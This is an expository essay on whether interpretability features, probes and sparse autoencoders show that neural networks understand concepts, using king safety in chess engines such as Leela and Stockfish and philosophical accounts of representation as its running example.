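# Do interpretable features show that a neural network understands a concept?

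## Features, concepts and the chess programs used to test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between those units (the weights) until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers have to recover it by examining the trained network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) surveys the methods they use on language models, but some of the most detailed work concerns chess. A chess example also shows most of the difficulty in judging whether a network understands a concept. If a chess network has a feature (a small part that researchers can pick out and measure) that fires whenever a king is exposed to attack, does the network understand king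 safety?

People disagree about what it takes to understand a concept, with standards ranging from responding reliably in ordinary positions to using the concept correctly wherever it applies. The answer also depends on what a feature is and which parts of a chess program, other than the network, might be responsible for its play.

### Features inside a network

When a network processes an input, each neuron takes on a number called its activation. The activations of a layer together define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a neuron, or more generally a direction in that space, that tends to respond to one recognisable property of the input. To read the feature, one multiplies each activation by the matching component of the direction and adds up the products, and the feature fires when the total is high.

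Researchers look for directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. The same neuron may respond to exposed kings and to some unrelated pawn formation. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons, using directions that overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the other two readings are −½, which the network can set to zero. If the first two are both active at strength 1, their readings are only ½ each. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as features rarely occur together. But a researcher who examines the network one neuron at a time may miss a feature that is present, or label a neuron as representing one feature when it responds to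 several.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It converts a layer's activations x into a much longer list f of feature activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up the directions of the few features that are active. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the rebuilt activations, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the feature activations, and λ sets the price of using them. A high price yields fewer active features and a worse copy, a trade-off that Naseem lists among the method's limitations. Nothing in the loss refers to kings or to anything else that people have words for. The names come later, when a researcher looks at the inputs on which a feature fires most strongly and notices a common theme.

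A transcoder has a similar sparse design, but it learns to reproduce a layer's output from the layer's input. Researchers can then trace a computation through a few readable features instead of many entangled neurons. The transcoder is a substitute for the layer, so it may compute the output differently even when the results closely match.

These tools produce several kinds of finding that are easy to confuse. A feature firing on exposed kings is a correlation between a number inside the network and a property of the board. An attribution scores how much the feature contributed to one output, such as the rating of a move. A probe result measures how well a small separate model can use the network's activations to predict a concept the researcher chose beforehand. An intervention changes the activations, for instance by setting the feature to zero, and shows the effect on the output. Naseem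 warns that an accurate probe does not establish that the network uses the information, and reserves the label "gold standard" for activation patching, an intervention that replaces activations from one input with those from another.

### Search and evaluation

A chess program, or engine, chooses its moves by search and evaluation. Search examines the possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. Evaluation scores the positions where the search stops, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so +200 means White has an advantage worth about two extra pawns.

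Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, illustrates the separate roles of evaluation and search with a well-known sacrifice, the Greek gift. Material is equal and White has slightly more space, so evaluation without search gives White a small advantage. Search then finds a line in which White sacrifices a bishop on h7 to draw out the black king and checks it with a knight. Every continuation ends in checkmate or a gain of material for White. Those final positions are easy to score, and passing their scores back up the line changes the evaluation of the original position to a large advantage for White.

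Black's king was in danger in that position, but a program with no term or feature for king safety could detect this by searching a few moves ahead, recognising checkmate and counting material. So good play around exposed kings is weak evidence about what the evaluation contains, unless researchers switch the search off.

Most positions do not resolve so quickly. The search has to stop somewhere in the middle of the game, and the evaluation must then judge matters like king safety directly. For decades programmers wrote that judgement by hand, as a sum of named terms. In simplified form:

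score = w₁ × material + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × king safety + …

Each term compares White's position with Black's, and each weight w sets how much that term counts. Anyone who reads the code can see how much king safety added to a given score. But somebody must first turn the concept into a formula, and strong players cannot always help. Klein reports that Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the program Shredder, asked a strong player why one of its moves was bad and learned only that one doesn't play that way. A named term can also be misleading. In 2008 the program Rybka, ahead on material in a blocked position against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, avoided a draw by repetition and eventually lost.

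A learned evaluation replaces the sum with a neural network. It is often more accurate, but it returns only the total, without the breakdown. To measure how much individual pieces contributed to Stockfish 17's evaluation, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, had to run the engine on each position with and without the piece and take the difference. They then trained a model to predict these differences. The model estimated that a black bishop on g7 was worth about four and a half pawns when White's pawns blocked its diagonal and about nine and a half when it was helping an attack.

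### AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

AlphaZero, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, started from the rules of chess and learned by playing millions of games against itself. Its network receives the locations of the pieces over the last eight half-moves, along with a few counts such as the number of repetitions. It has two outputs. The policy head assigns a probability to each possible move, and the value head predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

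Both outputs feed a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, set out in detail. The program runs through the tree of continuations many times. At each position s it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + C × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where Q is the average value found so far behind that move, P is the policy head's rating, N(s) counts all visits to moves from the position, N(s,a) counts visits to this move, and C controls how widely the search explores. A move with a high rating gets attention early, and the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. In the end the program plays the move with the most visits.

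Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the predicted result, z is the actual result, p is the policy head's output, π is the share of search visits that each move received, and the last term keeps the weights small. The formula contains no human concepts. It trains the value head to predict who wins and the policy head to predict, before any search, how the search will divide its visits among the moves.

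DeepMind never released AlphaZero. In 2018 volunteers began Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open reproduction whose networks anyone can download. These networks have the same two outputs as AlphaZero's. Since 2022 the project has used transformers, the type of network behind language models, and has treated the 64 squares of the board as 64 tokens. Most of the newer networks learn from data from earlier self-play runs. They play at about grandmaster strength with a single evaluation per move, which makes Leela well suited to studying the network apart from the search.

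The policy head can strongly influence the search. Maharaj and colleagues gave Leela a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame study with a forced checkmate in 15 moves. Its policy head gave the winning knight check a probability of 7.4%, against 15.8% for a knight capture. Leela then searched 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed the capture, and did not find the mate. After the researchers supplied the first move, Leela found the rest within 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish 14 searched about 500 million from the same point. However, Stockfish found the first move unaided, after about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor.

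Stockfish, also a free program maintained by volunteers, relies on a much faster and broader search. Its alpha-beta search abandons a line as soon as the opponent has a reply that makes the line worse than an alternative already found. The Stockfish team says version 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, so evaluating a position has to take very little computation. Up to version 11, the evaluation was a hand-written sum. Stockfish 12, released in 2020, introduced an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, a small network whose single output is the score. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program updates the first layer's results instead of recomputing them. In matches against version 11, version 12 typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost. Stockfish kept the hand-written code in a minor role until version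 16.1 removed it.

The first of these networks learned to predict what the hand-written evaluation would conclude after a moderately deep search. Later ones learned from a different source. For version 19, released in September 2026, the Stockfish developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. So researchers who find the same concept in Leela and in a recent Stockfish have not made two independent discoveries. People also still choose the inputs to Stockfish's network, which chess programmers call "features" in a different sense of the word. Version 18 added inputs that mark threatened pieces, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. We should expect a network with threat inputs to respond to threats.

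In late 2026 Stockfish is the strongest of the three. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 to 41 in the final of Season 29 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which ended in April. Leela came third in the qualifying league with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and Reckless with 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. This was the first final Leela had missed since 2022. AlphaZero no longer competes, and Maharaj and colleagues judged in 2021 that Leela had far surpassed it.

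### Elo ratings

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which convert results into a scale of strength. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. One can also run the formula backwards. Stockfish beat Leela 57–43 in the final of Season 26 in 2024, and a score of 0.57 corresponds to a lead of 49 points, the figure that the Leela Chess Zero project lists. The project gives an error margin of 49 points as well, so even a hundred games between close rivals leave the true gap quite uncertain. Between distant generations there is no such doubt. Tang and colleagues cite ratings of 2747 for the original Stockfish and 3692 for version 18, a difference at which the older program should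 expect less than half a point from a hundred games.

Chess ratings are meaningful only as differences between players in the same pool. In autumn 2025 the testing group CCRL (2025) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 4081 on its list for Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions, and at 3797 on a separate list for a variant that shuffles each side independently. Human and engine ratings can't simply be subtracted from each other either. Nodirbek Abdusattorov, the world number five in early 2026, was rated 2770.5 according to *Tata Steel Chess 2026* (2026), on a scale based on games between people. That Stockfish ranks above human players is not in dispute, and its team describes it as stronger than any human even on old hardware.

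### Why researchers use games

A chess program's rating establishes whether it plays well before anyone examines its network. Most of the abilities people attribute to language models are not established in advance like this. The rating does, however, measure the whole program, including its search. Because chess also has exact rules, a researcher can set up a legal position, remove one pawn from in front of the king, and know precisely what has changed.

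Many chess concepts are also computable. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out that chess engines already contain code for a wide range of them, from the existence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way forward) to mobility to a full evaluation. A computer can use this code to label a large set of positions automatically, and researchers can then compare the labels with a network's activations. They chose AlphaZero partly because it saw no human games. A network that learns from human examples and labels may contain human concepts only because its training data put them there, but this can't explain any human concepts found in AlphaZero.

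An engine's code captures a concept only in simplified form, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, and this matters more for some concepts than for others. Whether a pawn is passed is a yes-or-no question, but a king-safety score depends on the programmers' choices, such as how much weight to give missing pawn cover relative to nearby attackers. When a network's feature doesn't match that score for a position, either could be wrong.

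## What understanding a concept would require of a network

Philosophers have proposed different standards for understanding a concept. Some concern how a feature relates to what it stands for. Others concern how the rest of the network uses the feature, or whether the network can combine the concept with others in new ways.

### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea, common among philosophers of knowledge, that understanding something means grasping the connections within it. They divide the understanding language models might have into three tiers and tie each to a kind of mechanism that interpretability researchers have found.

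Conceptual understanding, the lowest tier, rests on features. A concept lets a person recognise one thing under many descriptions, and a feature can do a similar job inside a network. The main example is a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is a picture or text in any of several languages. The feature must also be specific, reaching its highest activations only when the bridge is present, because a feature for famous landmarks would fire on the bridge too. A sceptic can still object that any network that predicts well must compress its data, and that compression produces internal variables that correlate with things in the world. Beckmann and Queloz answer that changing the feature changes the output in a way that fits the concept. They conclude that the model has a "functional analogue" of conceptual understanding.

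To count as evidence that a chess network understands king safety, a feature should fire on missing pawn cover, on an open file next to the king, and on a queen and knight gathering nearby. It should fire less strongly when the same queen and knight attack something on the far side of the board. Increasing its activation should make the network predict a worse result for the side whose king is exposed. King safety is a matter of degree, so the activation should also rise as the king's situation gets worse. This evidence is limited because researchers test a feature on only a sample of inputs, and it may not fire on a dangerous position that looks unlike those in the sample.

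The middle tier, state-of-the-world understanding, consists of connections between features that happen to hold, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist. A network can store such a fact in weights that link one feature to another. It can also track facts that change. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which a single move can flip many discs to the other colour. Neel Nanda and colleagues later read the state of every square from the model's activations, using simple probes that distinguished "mine", "yours" and "empty". When the researchers altered the internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. AlphaZero and Leela have less to reconstruct because they receive the piece locations as input, but they would still have to work out facts such as which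 squares around the black king White currently attacks.

Principled understanding, the highest tier, rests on circuits, groups of components that together carry out one computation. The clearest case comes from a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap around as hours do on a clock and 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had turned each number a into angles 2πka/113, for five different whole numbers k. It added the angles using the school identity

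cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and its score for each candidate answer c then amounted to

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every term of the sum equals 1 when c is correct. A single value of k would not be reliable, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one, 13. With k = 1, the answer 14 scores 0.998, and with k = 2, so do 69 and 70. But wrong answers that score highly for one k score poorly for another, so the sum is highest for 13. The researchers switched off the circuit, or everything except the circuit, at different stages of training, and showed that the circuit had formed before the network lost its memorised answers.

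The equivalent for king safety would be a procedure that weighs cover, attackers and the stage of the game. Once the queens are off the board, a king in the centre is usually an asset, so a network that only counts missing pawns will misjudge many endgames. However, king safety may not have an exact rule for a network to discover, as modular addition does, so nobody can say in advance what compact circuit to look for.

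### Shallow mechanisms alongside good ones

Beckmann and Queloz concede that finding such mechanisms does not show how a model usually works. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that vary widely in quality and run in parallel. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at about 92 while others work out the last digit, and together they produce 95. Othello-GPT relies less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simple rules of thumb take less computation when few squares remain.

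Researchers have found a circuit in a language model that processes the logical form of arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can override it. The model accepts a valid argument concluding that apples are fruits more readily than an equally valid one concluding that some apples are institutions. Some evidence suggests that good and bad mechanisms can be separated. Merullo and colleagues removed weights that mattered only for particular inputs, which suppressed verbatim recitation and largely preserved logical reasoning.

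Beckmann and Queloz point out that people use shortcuts too. In their view, people can notice when a shortcut fails and override it, whereas language models seem to lack central control over their mechanisms. They therefore think a model can have real understanding and still not deserve the trust we would give a person with the same understanding. Similarly, finding an excellent king-safety feature in a chess network doesn't show how often that feature determines the network's moves. The network could still choose a particular move because of a cruder association, such as an enemy queen near the king.

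### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, addresses a narrower matter than understanding, namely what it takes for part of a network to represent a property. She splits the network in two. The earlier layers turn an input s into activations h(s), and the later layers turn h(s) into an output. For a given task, the activations represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

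- Information: the activations carry information about Z.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, and does not call them necessary and sufficient conditions.

Information has a standard measure. The mutual information between a feature R and a property z is

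I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

where the entropy H(R) is the average surprise in the feature's value, and H(R | z) is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows z. Say that half of all positions contain an exposed king, and that a feature fires in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Then H(R) is 1 bit, H(R | z) is about 0.47, and the feature carries 0.53 bits about king safety. Any value above zero counts as some information, so a feature that merely detects enemy queens would pass as well.

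Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* why theories of this kind make probes relevant. If representing something means carrying information about it, an accurate probe is fairly direct evidence of representation. But they note that in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that a king is exposed only if the king really is exposed. If representation were information in that sense, a state could never represent something falsely.

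Harding wants to allow for mistaken representations because they help explain a network's failures. In her invented example, a language model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Similarly, a chess network might reject a good pawn advance because its feature for an unsafe king fires when the king is safe. The activation is an error because later layers then process the position as if the king were unsafe. So a misfire does not show that the network lacks the concept. But if misfires occur on a whole class of positions, it becomes more plausible that the feature correctly represents something narrower, such as missing pawns on one side of the board. The criterion sets no threshold for how many errors should persuade us of that.

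In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes conditions for representation that overlap with Harding's. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances, including changes that never actually occur, would not disrupt it. Yetman considers the conditions jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are all necessary.

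The two accounts differ over misrepresentation. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with this map as with a perfect one, while a driver who consistently misreads an accurate map will keep getting lost. Accuracy alone therefore explains neither success nor failure, so Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion. A king-safety feature that works only for castled kings resembles the highway map. It can satisfy Yetman's conditions and support excellent play as long as the kings have castled. Yetman explicitly leaves open whether such representations amount to concepts or understanding.

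Functional-role accounts go further and hold that what a state does in the system determines which concept it is. On these accounts, someone who never connects "bachelor" with "unmarried" does not have the concept of a bachelor, even if they can reliably pick bachelors out of a crowd. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) credits Wittgenstein with a related suggestion, that to have a concept is to appreciate its role in thought and practice. In chess, a player has a reason to exchange queens if their own king is exposed, to open lines if their opponent's king is exposed, and to castle if their own king might become exposed. A feature that lowers the value head's prediction but doesn't affect the policy head's ratings of such moves has only part of this role. Supporters of functional-role accounts would have to say how much of the role is enough for the network to have the concept.

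### Free combination, lookup tables and competence

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test called the generality constraint: anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, and that b is F, for a reasonable range of other properties and things. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the constraint as influential and reports that many theorists require concepts to recombine freely. One attraction of the constraint is that it fits the productivity of thought, which is people's ability to think an unlimited number of different thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists productivity among the main reasons for believing that concepts are mental representations.

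By this test, a network that registers exposure for a black king on g8 should also be able to register it for a white king, a king on the other wing, and a king in an endgame. It should also be able to combine exposure with other conditions, such as a blocked centre or an absent queen. Whether it must do more depends on how strictly one reads Evans. A chess network cannot represent an exposed army or a safe bank, so requiring unrestricted combination would rule out every chess network before anyone looked inside it. *The Generality of Particular Thought* objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version of the requirement and defends a weaker one. A requirement limited to combinations that can occur on a board is at least one that some chess networks could meet and others could fail.

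Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment shows why good behaviour may not be enough for understanding. Block imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Chess endgame tablebases are real tables of this kind. They store the outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that consults them plays those endings perfectly, including the ones in which a king is chased to checkmate. No part of the program works out whether a king is safe. Anyone who denies that it understands king safety must think understanding requires something other than correct moves.

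A plain lookup table fails outside its entries. As Yetman notes, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives no answer for 13 × 12. Othello-GPT still made legal moves 99.98% of the time after its trainers withheld a quarter of the game tree, which is evidence that it isn't such a table. A system that uses approximate retrieval is more flexible, because it treats a new input like the stored inputs it most resembles. Yetman describes a translation program that sorts words by their pairs of adjacent letters. If it has stored the French for "kitten", it can translate "kitty" correctly. Yetman argues that the stored categories are themselves representations, which seems right. But the program might also translate "kitchen" as "kitten", because "kitchen" shares as many letter pairs with "kitten" as "kitty" does. A chess network could classify positions by their resemblance to familiar attacks,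 and make the same kind of mistake when the resemblance is superficial.

Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for systems, including evolved organisms and computers, that do the right thing without grasping why it is right. A chess network might defend exposed kings well because training rewarded the moves that did so, even though nothing in it represents why exposure loses games. Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of further competences. His phrase is a reason not to infer comprehension from good play, but a test for comprehension would have to specify which further competences count.

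### Must there be a feature for each concept?

Most of these standards are easiest to apply if the network has a distinct king-safety feature to examine. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, questions the assumption that such a feature exists. Smith distinguishes two versions of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The weak version, which Smith considers well supported, says that some or many features are directions. The strong version says that all or nearly all are. Researchers often also assume monosemanticity, meaning that each direction has a single meaning that people can interpret in isolation. If both the strong version and monosemanticity were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network.

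Smith doubts that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. "Dog", for example, could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds. A network might represent coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features, while a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity learns a separate feature for each of the nine combinations. The same could happen with exposed kings if the autoencoder learned a separate feature for each square. The features would then be narrow because of the autoencoder, and would not show that the network's grasp of the concept was narrow.

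Some of a network's variables may also correspond to nothing in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could work out what the counter means by looking at the inputs on which its value is highest. Smith found a related problem with features that marked nouns as singular or plural within a particular circuit. Judging by the inputs on which they fired most strongly, many of them looked like features for something more specific. On this view, a feature's meaning comes from how the network uses it, which may vary with context.

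Smith's most general argument comes from Dennett, who held that computation is possible without representation. A network could choose a knight move by looking up an internal statement of how knights move and applying it. It could also have circuits that simply produce legal knight moves, so that its knowledge of the rule is tacit. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because if using each explicit representation required another one, the system would never finish. Similarly, when AlphaZero selects a move after a deep search, the reasons for the choice may be spread over thousands of evaluated positions and not written down anywhere. So failing to find a king-safety feature in a program does not show that it handles king safety badly. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory defends the compatible view that a network may contain several kinds of representation in several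 formats.

Readers of Smith's essay mostly agreed with it, but some tested its argument. One gave a reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions, which is that when a network must choose between two options, the boundary between them has a direction at right angles to it. Smith replied that whether networks do this is an empirical question. Another reader doubted that researchers can use existing methods to tell whether the strong hypothesis is false, or true but with features people cannot interpret. Smith agreed that such tests are hard to devise, and elsewhere in the discussion cited work showing that one-dimensional features cannot account for everything networks represent. The same reader had found that steering works poorly for many concepts, and took this as weak evidence that networks do not represent them as directions. A third defended the principle Dennett attacked,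 conceding only that the representation may be weak when the problem is complex.

In a later review of the essay, Smith judged that it had been too cautious. Smith asked how, if a network understands a concept by activating a feature, the feature understands the concept. The feature can't itself understand anything, so any understanding has to lie in how the network produces and uses it. This argument doesn't challenge a demonstration that a particular feature exists and affects the output, but it does undermine the inference from a catalogue of features to a complete account of what the network can do. Smith still regards sparse autoencoders as useful for exploration.

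### Four claims about a network and a concept

These standards suggest four claims that researchers can test separately. This working division draws on the sources above but is not an agreed standard in philosophy or interpretability.

| Claim | What it means for king safety |
|---|---|
| The concept is readable | A feature or probe predicts, from the network's activations, how safe the king is |
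| The network computes it | The network itself works out how safe the king is, and the probe does not do that work |
| The network uses it | Later layers rely on the result, so changing it changes the evaluation or the choice of move |
| The network uses it correctly across its range | The result and its effects are right wherever king safety matters, including in unfamiliar positions |

Readability corresponds to Harding's information criterion, which is easy to satisfy on its own. A chess position contains everything needed to work out king safety, so any layer that preserves the position carries that information, and a powerful enough probe could work out king safety itself. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers have taken good probe performance to indicate several different things, including the quality of a representation and how easily one can extract information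 from it.

The claim about computation therefore needs separate evidence, such as a simple probe that succeeds on a late layer but fails on the raw board. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic's comparison with climate models. A suitable classifier could recover jet streams from a climate model even if none of the model's variables represented one, yet few people would say the model understands jet streams. The sceptic would likewise deny that a network understands the board if only a complicated probe can recover it. This is why Beckmann and Queloz give weight to the success of simple probes on Othello-GPT.

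The claim about use combines Harding's second criterion with Yetman's demand for a causal role. Changing the feature has to change the output in a way that fits the concept. If increasing the activation of a king-safety feature makes the network play random moves, the feature affects the output, but this doesn't show that the network uses it as information about king safety.

The fourth claim, that the network uses the concept correctly across its range, draws on Evans's constraint, Yetman's robustness and the idea of principled understanding. A network shows locally triggered competence when it uses a concept correctly in familiar cases but fails elsewhere in the concept's range. The third claim then holds, but the fourth does not. The fourth claim is best treated as a matter of degree, because even strong human chess players misjudge king safety, and requiring perfection would deny the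 concept to everyone.

Philosophers would disagree about whether a network understood king safety if all four claims were true of it. Functional-role accounts most strongly support saying that it did, provided that "use" covers enough of the concept's role. Beckmann and Queloz require less, at least for conceptual understanding, since a specific and causally effective feature is enough for them. Other views require more. On the strict reading of Evans, a chess network has no concepts, because it can't combine king safety with anything outside chess. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a requirement that, in creatures that can deliberate, a concept be able to figure in conscious deliberation. Some theorists would not count a state as a concept if it belonged only to perception-like processing. Someone who thinks comprehension includes knowing why an exposed king is dangerous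 could accept all four claims and still deny that the network understands.

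## What it shows that a feature fires on a concept

Most evidence that a concept can be read from a network begins with a label, a short description of what the inputs that most strongly activate a feature have in common. Networks have too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure to label features and score the labels. For each feature, they showed the model GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated it most and asked for a short label, such as "sentiment terms". They then tested the label on 100 other passages. The feature fired on 50 of these, at varying strengths, and did not fire on the other 50, which they chose at random. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini, given only the label, guessed which passages made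 the feature fire. The label's score is the share of correct guesses.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A feature is sensitive to a concept if it fires whenever the concept is present, and specific to it if it fires only then. Sensitivity is measured as the share of inputs with the concept on which the feature fires, and specificity as the share of inputs without the concept on which it does not fire.

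Suppose a researcher has 10,000 chess positions, 1,000 of which contain an exposed king, and a feature behaves as follows:

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| King exposed | 500 | 500 |
| King safe | 600 | 8,400 |

Suppose also that the 100 strongest activations all come from exposed kings. Anyone who looks only at those will label the feature "exposed king" and find no exceptions. Over the full range, the feature fires on 500 of the 1,000 exposed kings, a sensitivity of 50%, and doesn't fire on 8,400 of the 9,000 safe kings, a specificity of about 93%. Even so, more than half of its firings (600 of 1,100) are false alarms, because safe kings are so common.

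A test like the one Korznikov and colleagues used would reveal the false alarms, since about 27 of the 50 positions where the feature fires would have safe kings. But it would barely show the poor sensitivity, because the 500 exposed kings that the feature misses are among 8,900 positions where it doesn't fire, and a random 50 of those would include only about three. To measure sensitivity, a researcher has to collect positions with exposed kings and count how often the feature fires.

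Real neurons can behave like this invented feature. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, examined ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. They also switched off each neuron in turn and measured the change in the network's accuracy and prediction error on every image. The 15 images that activated a neuron most, the only ones that one popular labelling method uses, accounted for just 0.26% of its total effect on average. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as snow and dog, each with its own weight, and test how well the sum predicts the neuron's activations on new images.

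A feature that responds to one concept in very different forms is better evidence of understanding. In October 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team described an "eye" feature in a language model in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The feature fires on eyes in ordinary text, in ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters) and in SVG code (instructions for drawing an image out of shapes). The word "eye", a letter "o" in an ASCII face and a line of code that draws a circle have almost nothing in common as strings of characters. A detector for particular strings could not connect them, so this is evidence that the network itself computes something close to the concept. The feature must also be specific to eyes, so it should not fire when the same "o" appears in a word or the same circle is a wheel. Even passing these tests would not show that the model uses the feature when it describes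 or draws a face.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. To score each explanation, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

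For each explanation, Huang and colleagues first observed the neuron on sentences containing words that fit the explanation and on sentences where the neuron fired, counting any activation above zero as firing. The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their explanations, and only 50% of their firings were on inputs that fit. Huang and colleagues call these precision and recall, because they treat the explanation as a prediction about the neuron. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

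GPT-4's scores had not revealed these errors because each score was based on ten excerpts, the five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

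Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time. In every category except numbers, neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words did much better, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% was still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. A correct label could fail such a test if many other neurons carry the same information, so the results are stronger evidence against using explanations to find the neurons that matter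 than against any one label.

Many later researchers switched from neurons to sparse-autoencoder features and began to include weaker activations when testing labels. The error rates that Huang and colleagues found come from an early method and a small model, so we should not assume that labels in 2026 are equally bad.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Even an accurate label may reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies can't predict text, but in many settings, especially with the larger models, their features received label scores similar to those from the trained models. The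 scores fell to about chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, which removed any consistent structure from the input.

One possible explanation is that a random network preserves structure that is already in its input. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list, mostly zeros, of the properties that are present, and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

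Wx = (WD)z

This is the same list z with new directions, so a sparse autoencoder may be able to recover it. The equation leaves out the non-linear steps in a real network, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that these steps may also preserve the structure, or even make it sparser. The label "the word *bishop*" could therefore be accurate for a feature in a random network, where the word would be readable even though the network had learned nothing about it.

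Heap and colleagues found that the features of random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while those of trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. Label scores do not measure this difference in features. However, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found lower label scores for random single-layer transformers than for trained ones, and Heap and colleagues also got lower scores for small random models.

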